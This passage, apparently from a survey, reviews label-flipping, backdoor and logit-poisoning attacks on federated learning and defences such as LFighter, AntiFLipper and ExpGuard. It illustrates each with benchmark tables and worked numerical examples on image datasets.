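Jebreel and colleagues varied the share of attackers from zero to 50%. The attackers relabelled 7 as 1 on MNIST, dogs as cats on CIFAR-10, and positive as negative in a set of film reviews. On MNIST, when all clients had the same mix of classes, the median, the trimmed mean and multi-Krum withstood 40% attackers, and even plain FedAvg did well. On CIFAR-10, when the class mix was mildly skewed across clients, every method except LFighter got worse as the number of attackers grew. The usual robust rules had trouble on CIFAR-10 even when clients had the same class mix, which is consistent with the fact that these rules compare whole updates.

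If each client holds only one class, LFighter needs more than two clusters, so it chooses the number from the data. It then compares clusters whose largest gradient belongs to the same class and excludes the smaller one, along with any update that fits no cluster. This worked on MNIST with 100 clients, ten of which held the source class and ten the target class. In this setting, LFighter can tolerate more attackers than honest clients that hold the source class, as long as there are fewer attackers than clients that hold the target class.

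### AntiFLipper: how well the global model fits each client

Rahman, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *AntiFLipper*, use a much simpler signal. Each client measures the global model's accuracy on its own given labels and sends the figure to the server along with its trained model. If honest clients dominate the global model, it will disagree with flipped labels, so attackers should report low accuracy. The server starts every client with the same trust score $\tau_j$ and updates it each round:

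$$\tau_j \leftarrow \tau_j \pm \alpha\,(\text{acc}_j - \text{acc}_{\text{avg}})^2,$$

with a plus for clients above the average and a minus for those below. It rescales the scores and uses them as weights when it averages the models. If a client's score drops below a threshold, the server leaves its model out, and after enough such rounds it expels the client for good.

The table gives overall accuracy for seven of the nine methods that Rahman and colleagues compared. In every test, 40% of the clients were attackers, and each attacker flipped the labels of several classes. The skewed data splits use a Dirichlet parameter of 1.

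| Method | MNIST, same mix | MNIST, skewed | CIFAR-10, same mix | CIFAR-10, skewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 51.85 | 53.99 | 47.21 | 50.95 |
| Median | 96.10 | 95.67 | 63.90 | 60.93 |
| Trimmed mean | 96.18 | 95.61 | 63.77 | 59.66 |
| Multi-Krum | 97.45 | 96.74 | 32.86 | 44.08 |
| FoolsGold | 0.36 | 3.58 | 70.13 | 56.01 |
| LFighter | 97.45 | 96.76 | 69.96 | 64.58 |
| AntiFLipper | 97.06 | 96.77 | 70.09 | 68.23 |

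Only AntiFLipper and LFighter do well in all four columns. On skewed CIFAR-10, AntiFLipper leads by 3.7 points and needs about a ninth of LFighter's server time. It also coped with attacks that began halfway through training or recurred every 15 rounds.

FoolsGold failed badly because it mistook honest clients for attackers. It gives less weight to clients whose updates resemble one another, because it assumes attackers coordinate. On MNIST with equal class mixes, honest clients' updates are also very similar, and Jebreel and colleagues had already found that FoolsGold penalised them there and let some of the attackers through. Accuracy with FoolsGold was 0.36%, much lower than with no defence. It was also far below the 10% that guessing would give, so the global model must have learned the attackers' labels.

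FedAvg also does much worse on MNIST here than in the LFighter tests, probably because these attackers flipped several classes instead of one. Flipping more classes makes the attack more harmful, but also easier for AntiFLipper to detect. Suppose the global model classifies 70% of images correctly. A client that flips all its labels reports an accuracy close to zero, and one that flips a single class out of ten reports about 63%. The squared gaps from 70% are 0.49 and 0.005, so the penalty for the targeted attack is about a hundred times smaller. Rahman and colleagues report no attack success rate, and their results do not show whether AntiFLipper would stop an attacker who only wants the model to classify horses as cats.

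An honest client can also have a gap of seven points, for instance if it photographs its animals in a dark yard. The score does not distinguish accidental errors from deliberate ones, so a careless clinic with many wrong labels loses trust as an attacker would and may be expelled. FedELC would instead try to correct the clinic's labels. The method also assumes that attackers run the accuracy check and report the result truthfully.

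### When plain averaging is more robust

Robust aggregation seems the obvious choice if some clients are dishonest. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, prove that it can be the wrong one when attackers only change labels. Their argument depends on two distances between gradients:

- $\xi$ is the largest distance between one honest client's gradient and the average of all honest clients. It grows as the clients' data become more different.
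- $A$ is the largest distance between an attacker's gradient and that same average.

Let $\delta$ be the share of clients that attack. A plain average of all the gradients is $(1-\delta)$ times the honest average plus $\delta$ times the attackers' average, so

$$\lVert \text{plain average} - \text{honest average} \rVert = \delta\,\lVert \text{attackers' average} - \text{honest average} \rVert \le \delta A .$$

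The error that remains after long training, which Peng and colleagues measure as the squared gradient of the honest clients' loss, is then of order $\delta^2 A^2$. This result is useful only if $A$ is bounded. A Byzantine client can make $A$ arbitrarily large by scaling up its update, but a label flipper is more restricted. In a simple linear classifier, each example contributes its features times $p - y$ to the gradient, and the entries of $p - y$ lie between $-1$ and 1 whatever the label. Peng and colleagues prove that $A$ is bounded for this classifier and measure bounded values in neural networks.

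A robust rule has a different problem because it removes or shrinks unusual updates, and many honest updates are unusual when clients' data differ a lot. Its error is of order $\rho^2\xi^2$, where $\rho$ describes how far the rule's output can stray from the honest average relative to the honest clients' spread. For any rule, $\rho$ is at least the smaller of $\delta/(1-2\delta)$ and 1.

The comparison therefore depends on $A$ and $\xi$. If clients have similar data, $\xi$ is small and a robust rule has the better bound. If each class belongs to a single client, $A$ and $\xi$ are of the same order and plain averaging has the better bound. The table gives values of the bounds for the second case in multiples of $\xi^2$, omitting constant factors. Centred clipping limits how far any update can lie from a reference point, and FABA repeatedly removes the update farthest from the average.

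| Rule | Order of the error | 10% attackers | 40% attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | $\delta^2$ | 0.010 | 0.16 |
| Trimmed mean | $\delta^2/(1-2\delta)^2$ | 0.016 | 4.0 |
| FABA | $\delta^2/(1-3\delta)^2$ | 0.020 | no guarantee |
| Centred clipping | $\delta$ | 0.100 | 0.40 |

Peng and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee an error of a lower order than $\delta^2\xi^2$ here, unless it knows which clients are honest. Plain averaging is optimal in that sense for any share of attackers, but this does not make it safe, because even the best possible guarantee is poor when 65% of clients are attackers.

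One of the ten clients was an attacker. It changed each label $b$ to $9-b$, or to the class to which the global model assigned the lowest probability. When all clients had the same class mix, plain averaging was clearly the worst choice for the linear classifier on MNIST, while for neural networks most rules came close to the accuracy without an attack. With a Dirichlet parameter of 1, FABA and LFighter were best for the linear classifier, and on CIFAR-10 they and plain averaging were best. When each client held only one class, plain averaging was best throughout, though less accurate than without an attack.

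No aggregation rule can close that last gap, because the attacker held all the examples of its class and the honest clients had none to train on. Plain averaging performs best because it keeps what the nine honest clients learned about their own classes, while the robust rules treat some of that as outliers.

Peng and colleagues then varied the skew on MNIST. Plain averaging was the best rule at every flipping rate when the Dirichlet parameter was 0.01, and at flipping rates up to 80% when it was 0.03. These values are extreme, since most tests of label correction use 0.5 or 1. LFighter also did worse under extreme skew, although it had succeeded in the one-class test of Jebreel and colleagues. In that test, ten clients shared each class and could form a cluster. With one client per class, no cluster can form, and LFighter's rule for extreme skew excludes any update that stands alone.

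The theorem also concerns the total error over all classes, not the attack success rate for a single class. An operator who chooses averaging because of the theorem has to be sure that attackers will only flip labels, and usually has no way to know this.

### Federations without a server

Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*, extend the result to federations with no server, where each participant averages its model with those of its neighbours in a network. A single attacker can then make up a large share of a participant's neighbourhood even if attackers are rare overall. When participants' data differ greatly, the error of the best robust rule they consider is of order $\delta_{\max}^2\xi^2$, where $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest share of attackers in any honest participant's neighbourhood, counting the participant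 itself. The error of a weighted average is of order $\delta^2\xi^2$, where $\delta$ is the share of attackers in the whole network.

In one network, one of ten participants is an attacker ($\delta = 0.1$), but some honest participants exchange models with only the attacker and one other honest participant ($\delta_{\max} = 1/3$). The bound for the robust rule is then about eleven times as high.

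Given sufficiently different data, Peng and colleagues find that the weighted average can do better under any of three conditions:

- The overall share of attackers is smaller than the largest local share.
- The honest participants are not all connected to one another once the attackers are removed.
- The honest participants have few connections and the local share of attackers is high.

Each condition had ten participants, one of them an attacker, and was tested on MNIST and CIFAR-100. When participants held entirely different classes, the weighted average was the best rule or among the best in all three networks. It had no such advantage when they held the same mix of classes, and some robust rules did better than it in the network where the local share was one third.

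### Attacks that leave the labels correct

Ovi and Gangopadhyay list ways to poison a client's data without changing the labels, such as adding noise to the examples or planting a hidden pattern in them. Suppose an attacker adds a small yellow square to its photos of cats and keeps the label "cat". The global model may learn that a yellow square means "cat", and the attacker can later make it misclassify a horse by adding the same square. The attacker's labels are all correct, so a label filter cannot detect the attack, however good its consensus is. The global model would also classify the marked cats correctly, so the attacker could truthfully report a high accuracy to AntiFLipper. LFighter looks for clients that disagree about a class, but the attacker labels cats the same way the other clients do.

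## When clients falsify the information behind the consensus

A Byzantine client can falsify the class thresholds, loss vectors or predictions it reports, unlike a label flipper that follows the protocol. False reports can lead honest clients to replace correct labels with wrong ones.

Attackers who falsify the information behind the consensus can bypass robust aggregation. If a false threshold makes every honest client relabel some cats as dogs, the honest models all learn the same mistake and none stands out.

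### False class thresholds

Suppose ten clients have equal numbers of images labelled "dog". Seven report a threshold of 0.70 for the class, and three attackers report 0.10. The mean is

$$\frac{7 \times 0.70 + 3 \times 0.10}{10} = 0.52 .$$

An image labelled "cat" with a dog probability of 0.60 is below the honest threshold of 0.70 but above the new one of 0.52, so a client that corrects labels changes its label to "dog". The same happens to any other image labelled "cat" whose dog probability is between the two thresholds. Some of these images really are dogs, but with the honest threshold the client would have left all these doubtful labels unchanged. If the attackers reported 1.00 instead, the mean would rise to 0.79, and a dog mislabelled "cat" with a dog probability of 0.75 would keep its wrong label.

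The median is 0.70 in both cases only because the honest clients agree exactly. If their thresholds were 0.60, 0.62, 0.65, 0.70, 0.85, 0.88 and 0.90, three reports of 0.10 would lower the median from 0.70 to about 0.64. That is still within the range of the honest reports, and the median stays in that range as long as attackers are a minority of the clients that report a threshold for the class. Attackers may not be a minority if the class is rare. If only two of the seven honest clients have dogs, three attackers who claim to have dogs outnumber them, and the median of the five reports is 0.10.

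Example counts are easier to abuse than thresholds, because a threshold must lie between 0 and 1 but a client can claim any number of examples. If nine honest clients each have 100 dog images and a threshold of 0.70, and one attacker claims 10,000 dog images and a threshold of 0.10, the count-weighted average is 0.15. An image labelled "cat" might then have a probability of 0.80 for "cat" and 0.20 for "dog". If the threshold for "cat" is 0.85, only the "dog" probability reaches its threshold, so the client relabels the image as "dog" even though its probability for "cat" is four times as high.

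An unweighted median ignores the counts, but it gives a client with three dog examples as much influence as one with 300. It also requires the server to see each client's report, so it does not work with encryption that reveals only sums. Capping the counts would be a compromise.

FedEFC avoids false thresholds because each client computes its own. But the server ends the first training phase when the average of the clients' reported accuracies stops improving. With ten clients per round, one false report can shift that average by up to ten percentage points. An inflated report could raise the average above what later rounds reach, which would end the phase before the model is accurate enough to be used to check labels.

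The drop in test accuracy depends on how many images lie in the affected range and how often the model misclassifies them. With a good model, few images have a dog probability between 0.52 and 0.70, but there may be many early in training.

### False losses and accuracies

In FedNoRo and FedELC, a client can get into the clean group by reporting falsely low losses. Reporting falsely high losses can also do harm, because one extreme value pushes the other clients' rescaled losses closer together.

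If an attacker reports a loss of 100 for every class and the other clients report between 0.2 and 1.2, the other clients' losses all fall between 0 and about 0.01 after rescaling. A two-group fit may put the attacker alone in the noisy group and all the others in the clean one. The attacker loses some of its weight, but the clients with wrong labels no longer correct them. The server could prevent this by replacing the losses with ranks, so that an extreme value moves the other clients by at most one place. But ranks turn tiny differences between similar clients into large ones.

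By reporting false accuracies, attackers can make AntiFLipper, the trust-score method of Rahman and colleagues, penalise honest clients. Suppose 40% of the clients are attackers who claim 100% accuracy, and the honest clients report 70%. The average is 82%, so each round an attacker's trust score rises by $0.18^2 = 0.032$ times the step size, and an honest client's falls by $0.12^2 = 0.014$ times the step size. If this continues, the server expels the honest clients.

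Using the median accuracy of 70% would stop the honest clients from losing trust, but the attackers would still gain it. Not rewarding above-average accuracy would be safer, since clients can easily overstate their accuracy.

### Clients that behave well at first

A client can also get into the clean group without lying. FedELC sorts clients once, after the warm-up, which in the common test ends after round 20 of 120. A client that trains honestly until then will report truthful, low losses. It can start flipping labels in round 21 and keep its full weight for the remaining 100 rounds.

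Sorting the clients again later would catch some of these attackers. But the loss becomes less informative as the model memorises wrong labels, which is why the server sorts clients early.

Lewis, Varadharajan and Noman (2023), in *Attacks against Federated Learning Defense Systems and their Mitigation*, call it an on-off attack when a client switches between honest and hostile behaviour. They studied two versions. In one, the client flips labels during its hostile phases. In the other, it is a free rider, sending updates without doing the training. Both versions evaded well-known defences that detect anomalies and scale each client's update accordingly.

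They also describe attacks that change another client's influence on the global model. "Good mouthing" increases it and "bad mouthing" reduces it. False loss vectors could have a similar effect, because the server compares each client with all the others. If attackers report very low losses for a class, an honest hospital with ordinary losses looks noisy.

Lewis and colleagues propose a training algorithm, Viceroy, and report that it mitigated all of these attacks in their experiments. They also prove that it converges and tolerates adversaries. Their work concerns defences that scale model updates, so it is only indirect evidence about methods that correct labels. But the weakness they identify, trusting a client because of its past behaviour, is greater in a method that evaluates each client only once.

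### Letting clients vote

Another idea is to let the clients vote on each update before the server uses it. *Enhancing Security in Federated Learning through Adaptive Consensus-Based Model Update Validation* (Alsulaimawi, 2024) gives a formula in which the server accepts an update if it gets enough votes. However, the printed algorithm uses a small trusted dataset with verified labels instead of votes. It adds each client's update to the model, tests the result on this dataset, and rejects the update if the loss is above a threshold.

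In the experiments, 20 of the 100 clients flipped labels. The results give some evidence about checking updates against trusted data, but none about dishonest voters. Even the evidence about trusted data is hard to use, because the reported figures are inconsistent and Alsulaimawi does not name the two competing methods. The final accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 85% in the text and 92.20% in the table. The detection rate is 85.33% and the share of missed attacks is 10.00%, though the two should add up to 100%.

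The threshold is meant to adapt to attacks. One of the printed formulas sets it to a starting value plus a multiple of the observed deviation caused by attacks. Unless that multiple is negative, the threshold rises during an attack, so the server accepts worse updates.

Alsulaimawi argues that voting is safe as long as fewer than half of the clients are adversarial. This may not be true if the clients' data differ. For example, suppose 20 of 100 clients are attackers who label horses as cats, and an update needs 51 votes to be accepted. Only 30 of the 80 honest clients have images of horses. The other 50 test the poisoned update on their own data, which can't reveal the attack, and vote for it. With the attackers' 20 votes, the update gets 70 and is accepted. Testing the update on a trusted dataset that includes horses would avoid this problem.

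### Federated distillation: predictions as labels

The evidence on false predictions includes measurements as well as constructed examples. The measurements come from federated distillation, in which clients exchange predictions instead of model weights. *On the Byzantine-Resilience of Distillation-Based Federated Learning* (Roux, Zimmer and Pokutta, 2024) studies a simple version called FedDistill. Each round works as follows.

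1. The server sends its model to the clients.
2. Each client trains the model on its private, labelled data.
3. Each client runs its trained model on a public set of unlabelled images and sends the server the class probabilities for every image.
4. The server averages the probabilities image by image and trains its own model on the public images, with the averages as soft labels.

The average in step 4 is a consensus label, and the public images have no given labels to check it against. Roux and colleagues train the server's model from scratch each round. They found that a model trained on the poor labels from the first rounds did not reach high accuracy later, even with longer training.

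### Why false predictions do less harm than false weights

In FedAvg, a single client that knows the other clients' weights can choose its own so that the average takes any value it likes. A prediction is a list of probabilities that add up to 1, which leaves much less room. If attackers make up a share $\alpha$ of the clients, the soft label is

$$\bar p = (1-\alpha)\,\bar p_{\text{honest}} + \alpha\,\bar p_{\text{attackers}} .$$

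Two lists of probabilities are never more than $\sqrt 2$ apart, so the attackers can move the soft label by at most $\sqrt 2\,\alpha$. Roux and colleagues show that the error in the server's gradient is also at most proportional to $\alpha$. The attackers can change what the server's model learns from, but they cannot set its weights directly.

The formula also gives the condition for changing a label. If all attackers put a probability of 1 on class $B$, it overtakes the honest clients' top class $A$ when

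$$\bar p_A - \bar p_B < \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha},$$

where both probabilities are honest averages. The right-hand side is 0.11 for 10% attackers, 0.43 for 30% and 0.82 for 45%. A small group can therefore change only the labels that honest clients already find doubtful, while a group of 45% can change all but the most confident ones. For a photo with honest probabilities of $(0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$ for cat, dog and horse, 45% attackers who all choose "horse" produce the soft label $(0.385, 0.11, 0.505)$.

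Roux and colleagues compared FedDistill with FedAvg on CINIC-10, a set of small photos that is larger than CIFAR-10 but has the same ten classes. FedAvg's accuracy collapsed when 10% of the clients sent random noise as weights. FedDistill's accuracy fell only from 80.2% to 76.9% when nine of 20 clients all sent the same random label for each image. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the attacks differed and FedAvg had no robust aggregation.

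The protection also disappears if the server averages clients' logits without first converting them to probabilities, because logits have no upper limit. Suppose nine honest clients send the logits $(5, 1, 0)$ for a cat and one attacker sends $(0, 0, 100)$. The average is $(4.5, 0.9, 10)$, so the consensus label is "horse". If the server converts each client's logits to probabilities first, the average is about 0.88 for "cat" and 0.11 for "horse".

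Experiments on MNIST fit this explanation. In *Logit Poisoning Attack in Distillation-based Federated Learning and its Countermeasures*, Yu, Zhu and Hu (2024) tested an attack that rearranges the logits to hide which classes are similar, then enlarges them. They tested it on three distillation systems, with attackers making up 10% to 30% of clients. At 30%, the attack clearly lowered accuracy in all three, but least in FedDF, which converts the averaged logits to probabilities and distils on the server. FedDF's server also computes the predictions itself from the clients' models, which may matter as much as those two features. In another system, DS-FL, a step that makes the averaged predictions more confident limited the damage when 10% or 20% of clients were attackers, but not at 30%.

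### Attacks on plain averaging

In some distillation systems, each client keeps its own model and trains it both to fit its given labels and to match the averaged predictions that the server sends back. In *Logits Poisoning Attack in Federated Distillation*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2024) attacked two such systems, FD and FedCache, with 50 clients and a Dirichlet parameter of 1. In their attack, FDLA, malicious clients reorder their scores so that the most likely class becomes the least likely and the second most likely class ranks first.

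With 30% attackers, average accuracy in FD on CIFAR-10 fell from 52.53% to 39.60%. Sending random numbers or zeros did nearly as much damage, with accuracies of 40.72% and 41.20%. But these averages include the attackers' own models. If the honest clients had stayed at 52.53% and the attackers' models had merely guessed, the average would have been

$$0.7 \times 52.53 + 0.3 \times 10 = 39.8 ,$$

almost exactly the reported figure. The same calculation for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, gives 58.1%, and the reported figure is 58.20%. So the attackers may have damaged only themselves.

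A follow-up paper, *Peak-Controlled Logits Poisoning Attack in Federated Distillation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), supports this reading. It repeats FDLA and reports the honest clients' results separately. With 30% FDLA attackers, the honest clients reached 57.82% in FD on CIFAR-10, compared with 56.08% without an attack.

The follow-up paper's new attack, PCFDLA, does hurt honest clients. The attackers train their own models properly, but send predictions that strongly favour the runner-up class and strongly reject all others, including the correct one. The table gives the honest clients' accuracy.

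| Dataset and system | No attack | 10% attackers | 20% attackers | 30% attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, FD | 56.08 | 53.05 | 45.15 | 41.15 |
| CIFAR-10, FedCache | 52.98 | 39.76 | 37.69 | 24.91 |
| SVHN, FD | 66.51 | 58.75 | 33.90 | 43.78 |
| SVHN, FedCache | 44.27 | 33.62 | 28.28 | 26.94 |

In FD on SVHN, 20% attackers did more damage than 30%, so single figures are not very reliable, but the general pattern is still clear. Accuracy also fell further as the attackers used larger scores, as expected if nothing limits the size of the logits.

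Tang and colleagues consider PCFDLA hard to detect because the attackers' models look similar to the honest ones when plotted. This similarity doesn't show whether the attack is hard to detect, because in federated distillation the server evaluates predictions, and PCFDLA's predictions are extreme. In these tests, the server used only plain averaging.

In Yu and colleagues' countermeasure, the server averages each client's logits for every class and clusters the clients by these averages. It assumes that the largest cluster is honest and weights each client by how closely its averages point in the same direction as that cluster's centre. With 30% attackers, this brought accuracy on MNIST close to the level without an attack.

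The weights depend on a setting called the temperature. At a temperature of 1, a client whose averages point in exactly the opposite direction still has $e^{-2}$, or 13.5%, of the weight of a client in perfect agreement. At 0.2, it has less than 0.01%. Because the weights don't account for the size of the logits, an attacker whose logits point roughly the right way but are very large gets a normal weight and can dominate the average, unless the server limits logit size separately.

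### LMA and CPA, and the ExpGuard defence

Roux and colleagues designed two attacks for the case where the server receives proper probabilities. In the loss maximisation attack (LMA), the attackers all vote for the class that the honest clients consider least likely. In the class prior attack (CPA), they vote for the class least similar to the honest clients' choice, for example "dog" for a photo of a ship. The tests favour the attackers, who see the honest predictions before sending their own. For CPA, they also use a pretrained model to determine which classes are similar, and real attackers may not have that information.

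In the table, nine of 20 clients are attackers and all clients have the same mix of classes. "Random" is the attack in which the attackers all send the same random label. The geometric median here combines the clients' predictions, whereas in MaskedOptim it combines their models. Cronus, an earlier defence, twice removes the most extreme predictions for an image until half of them are left.

| Dataset and attack | Mean | Geometric median | Cronus | ExpGuard |
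|---|---|---|---|---|
| CINIC-10, random | 76.9 | 79.3 | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| CINIC-10, LMA | 54.6 | 75.0 | 71.1 | 77.4 |
| CINIC-10, CPA | 45.9 | 71.2 | 65.9 | 79.2 |
| CIFAR-10, random | 84.6 | 85.4 | 84.7 | 85.4 |
| CIFAR-10, LMA | 73.4 | 83.3 | 80.6 | 85.4 |
| CIFAR-10, CPA | 68.4 | 78.4 | 74.5 | 85.5 |

Without attackers, accuracy was 80.2% on CINIC-10 and 87.7% on CIFAR-10. With plain averaging, CPA lowered accuracy on CINIC-10 by 34 points, and ExpGuard recovered 33 of them. On CIFAR-10, ExpGuard recovered 17 of the 19 points lost.

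The geometric median and Cronus judge each image separately. ExpGuard, the defence that Roux and colleagues propose, instead collects evidence about each *client* over all public images and all rounds. In each round it gives client $i$ an outlier score $\sigma_i$ and updates the client's weight:

$$p_i \leftarrow p_i\, e^{-\sigma_i}.$$

The server then averages the predictions with these weights. In the version shown in the table, the score measures how far the client's predictions lie from the rest along the direction in which predictions vary most. Attackers who want to move the average have to shift their predictions in the same direction, which increases the variation along it.

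The weights separate quickly. If an honest client scores 0.2 per round and an attacker 0.8, the honest client has $e^{0.6} = 1.8$ times the attacker's weight after one round and $e^{6} = 403$ times after ten. The weighting should also help against on-off attacks, because a client that behaves well for five rounds gains no advantage over honest clients, and the server lowers its weight in the round it starts to attack. Roux and colleagues did not test on-off attacks.

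However, attackers can disguise both attacks. Roux and colleagues did this by keeping each false prediction within the range of the honest clients' predictions for that image. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 66.8% without attackers. With ExpGuard, disguising LMA lowered accuracy from 57.2% to 49.3%, and disguising CPA lowered it from 62.1% to 46.4%. Plain averaging did slightly better than ExpGuard against the disguised attacks, but far worse against the undisguised ones. Roux and colleagues therefore recommend judging a defence by the attack that hurts it most. Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) similarly warn that flaws in the experimental set-up can create a false sense of security about defences against poisoning.

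Skewed data would probably make false predictions harder to detect, because honest clients that hold different classes vary more in their predictions for the same image. An honest client with unusual data would also get higher outlier scores, and ExpGuard would reduce its weight a little more in every round.

### What carries over to label filters

In federated distillation, all clients classify the same public images, so the server can compare their answers and notice if one client calls a ship a dog and the others don't. Tens of thousands of images give it plenty of evidence. Most label filters lack this shared evidence. A threshold for "dog" is a single number that a client computes from images nobody else has, so a report of 0.10 may be a lie, or it may come from an honest client whose dog photos are dark. A version of ExpGuard for thresholds would have only ten numbers per client per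 round, and it could easily mistake that honest client for an attacker.

The accuracy losses do not carry over directly to label filters either. In FedDistill the consensus is the only label an image has, whereas a client with a label filter starts from its given labels, and a false threshold changes only some of them. FD and FedCache are closer to label filtering because their honest clients also train on their given labels. PCFDLA still lowered those clients' accuracy in FD on CIFAR-10 by 15 points when 30% of clients were attackers. An attack on a filter that rewrites labels could do more lasting damage, because the client may keep the wrong labels after the attack ends.

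The argument about bounded reports applies more widely. A server can reject out-of-range thresholds, accuracies and FedSIR alignment scores because their ranges are fixed, but it has to set its own limits on losses, example counts and average features. Any method that averages or rescales losses, counts or features without such limits gives a single client far too much influence.

But most label filters run alongside FedAvg, where clients also send model weights, so an attacker can ignore the thresholds and send harmful weights. FedDistill limits the damage only because its clients send nothing but predictions. A federation that uses a label filter therefore needs both robust aggregation for the weights and some protection for the statistics, since neither replaces the other.

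If the server has public images, it can compute each client's predictions from the submitted model, as FedNed does, so a client can't send a harmless model and false predictions in the same round. A client can still submit a model trained to give wrong answers, but the server also averages that model into the global one.
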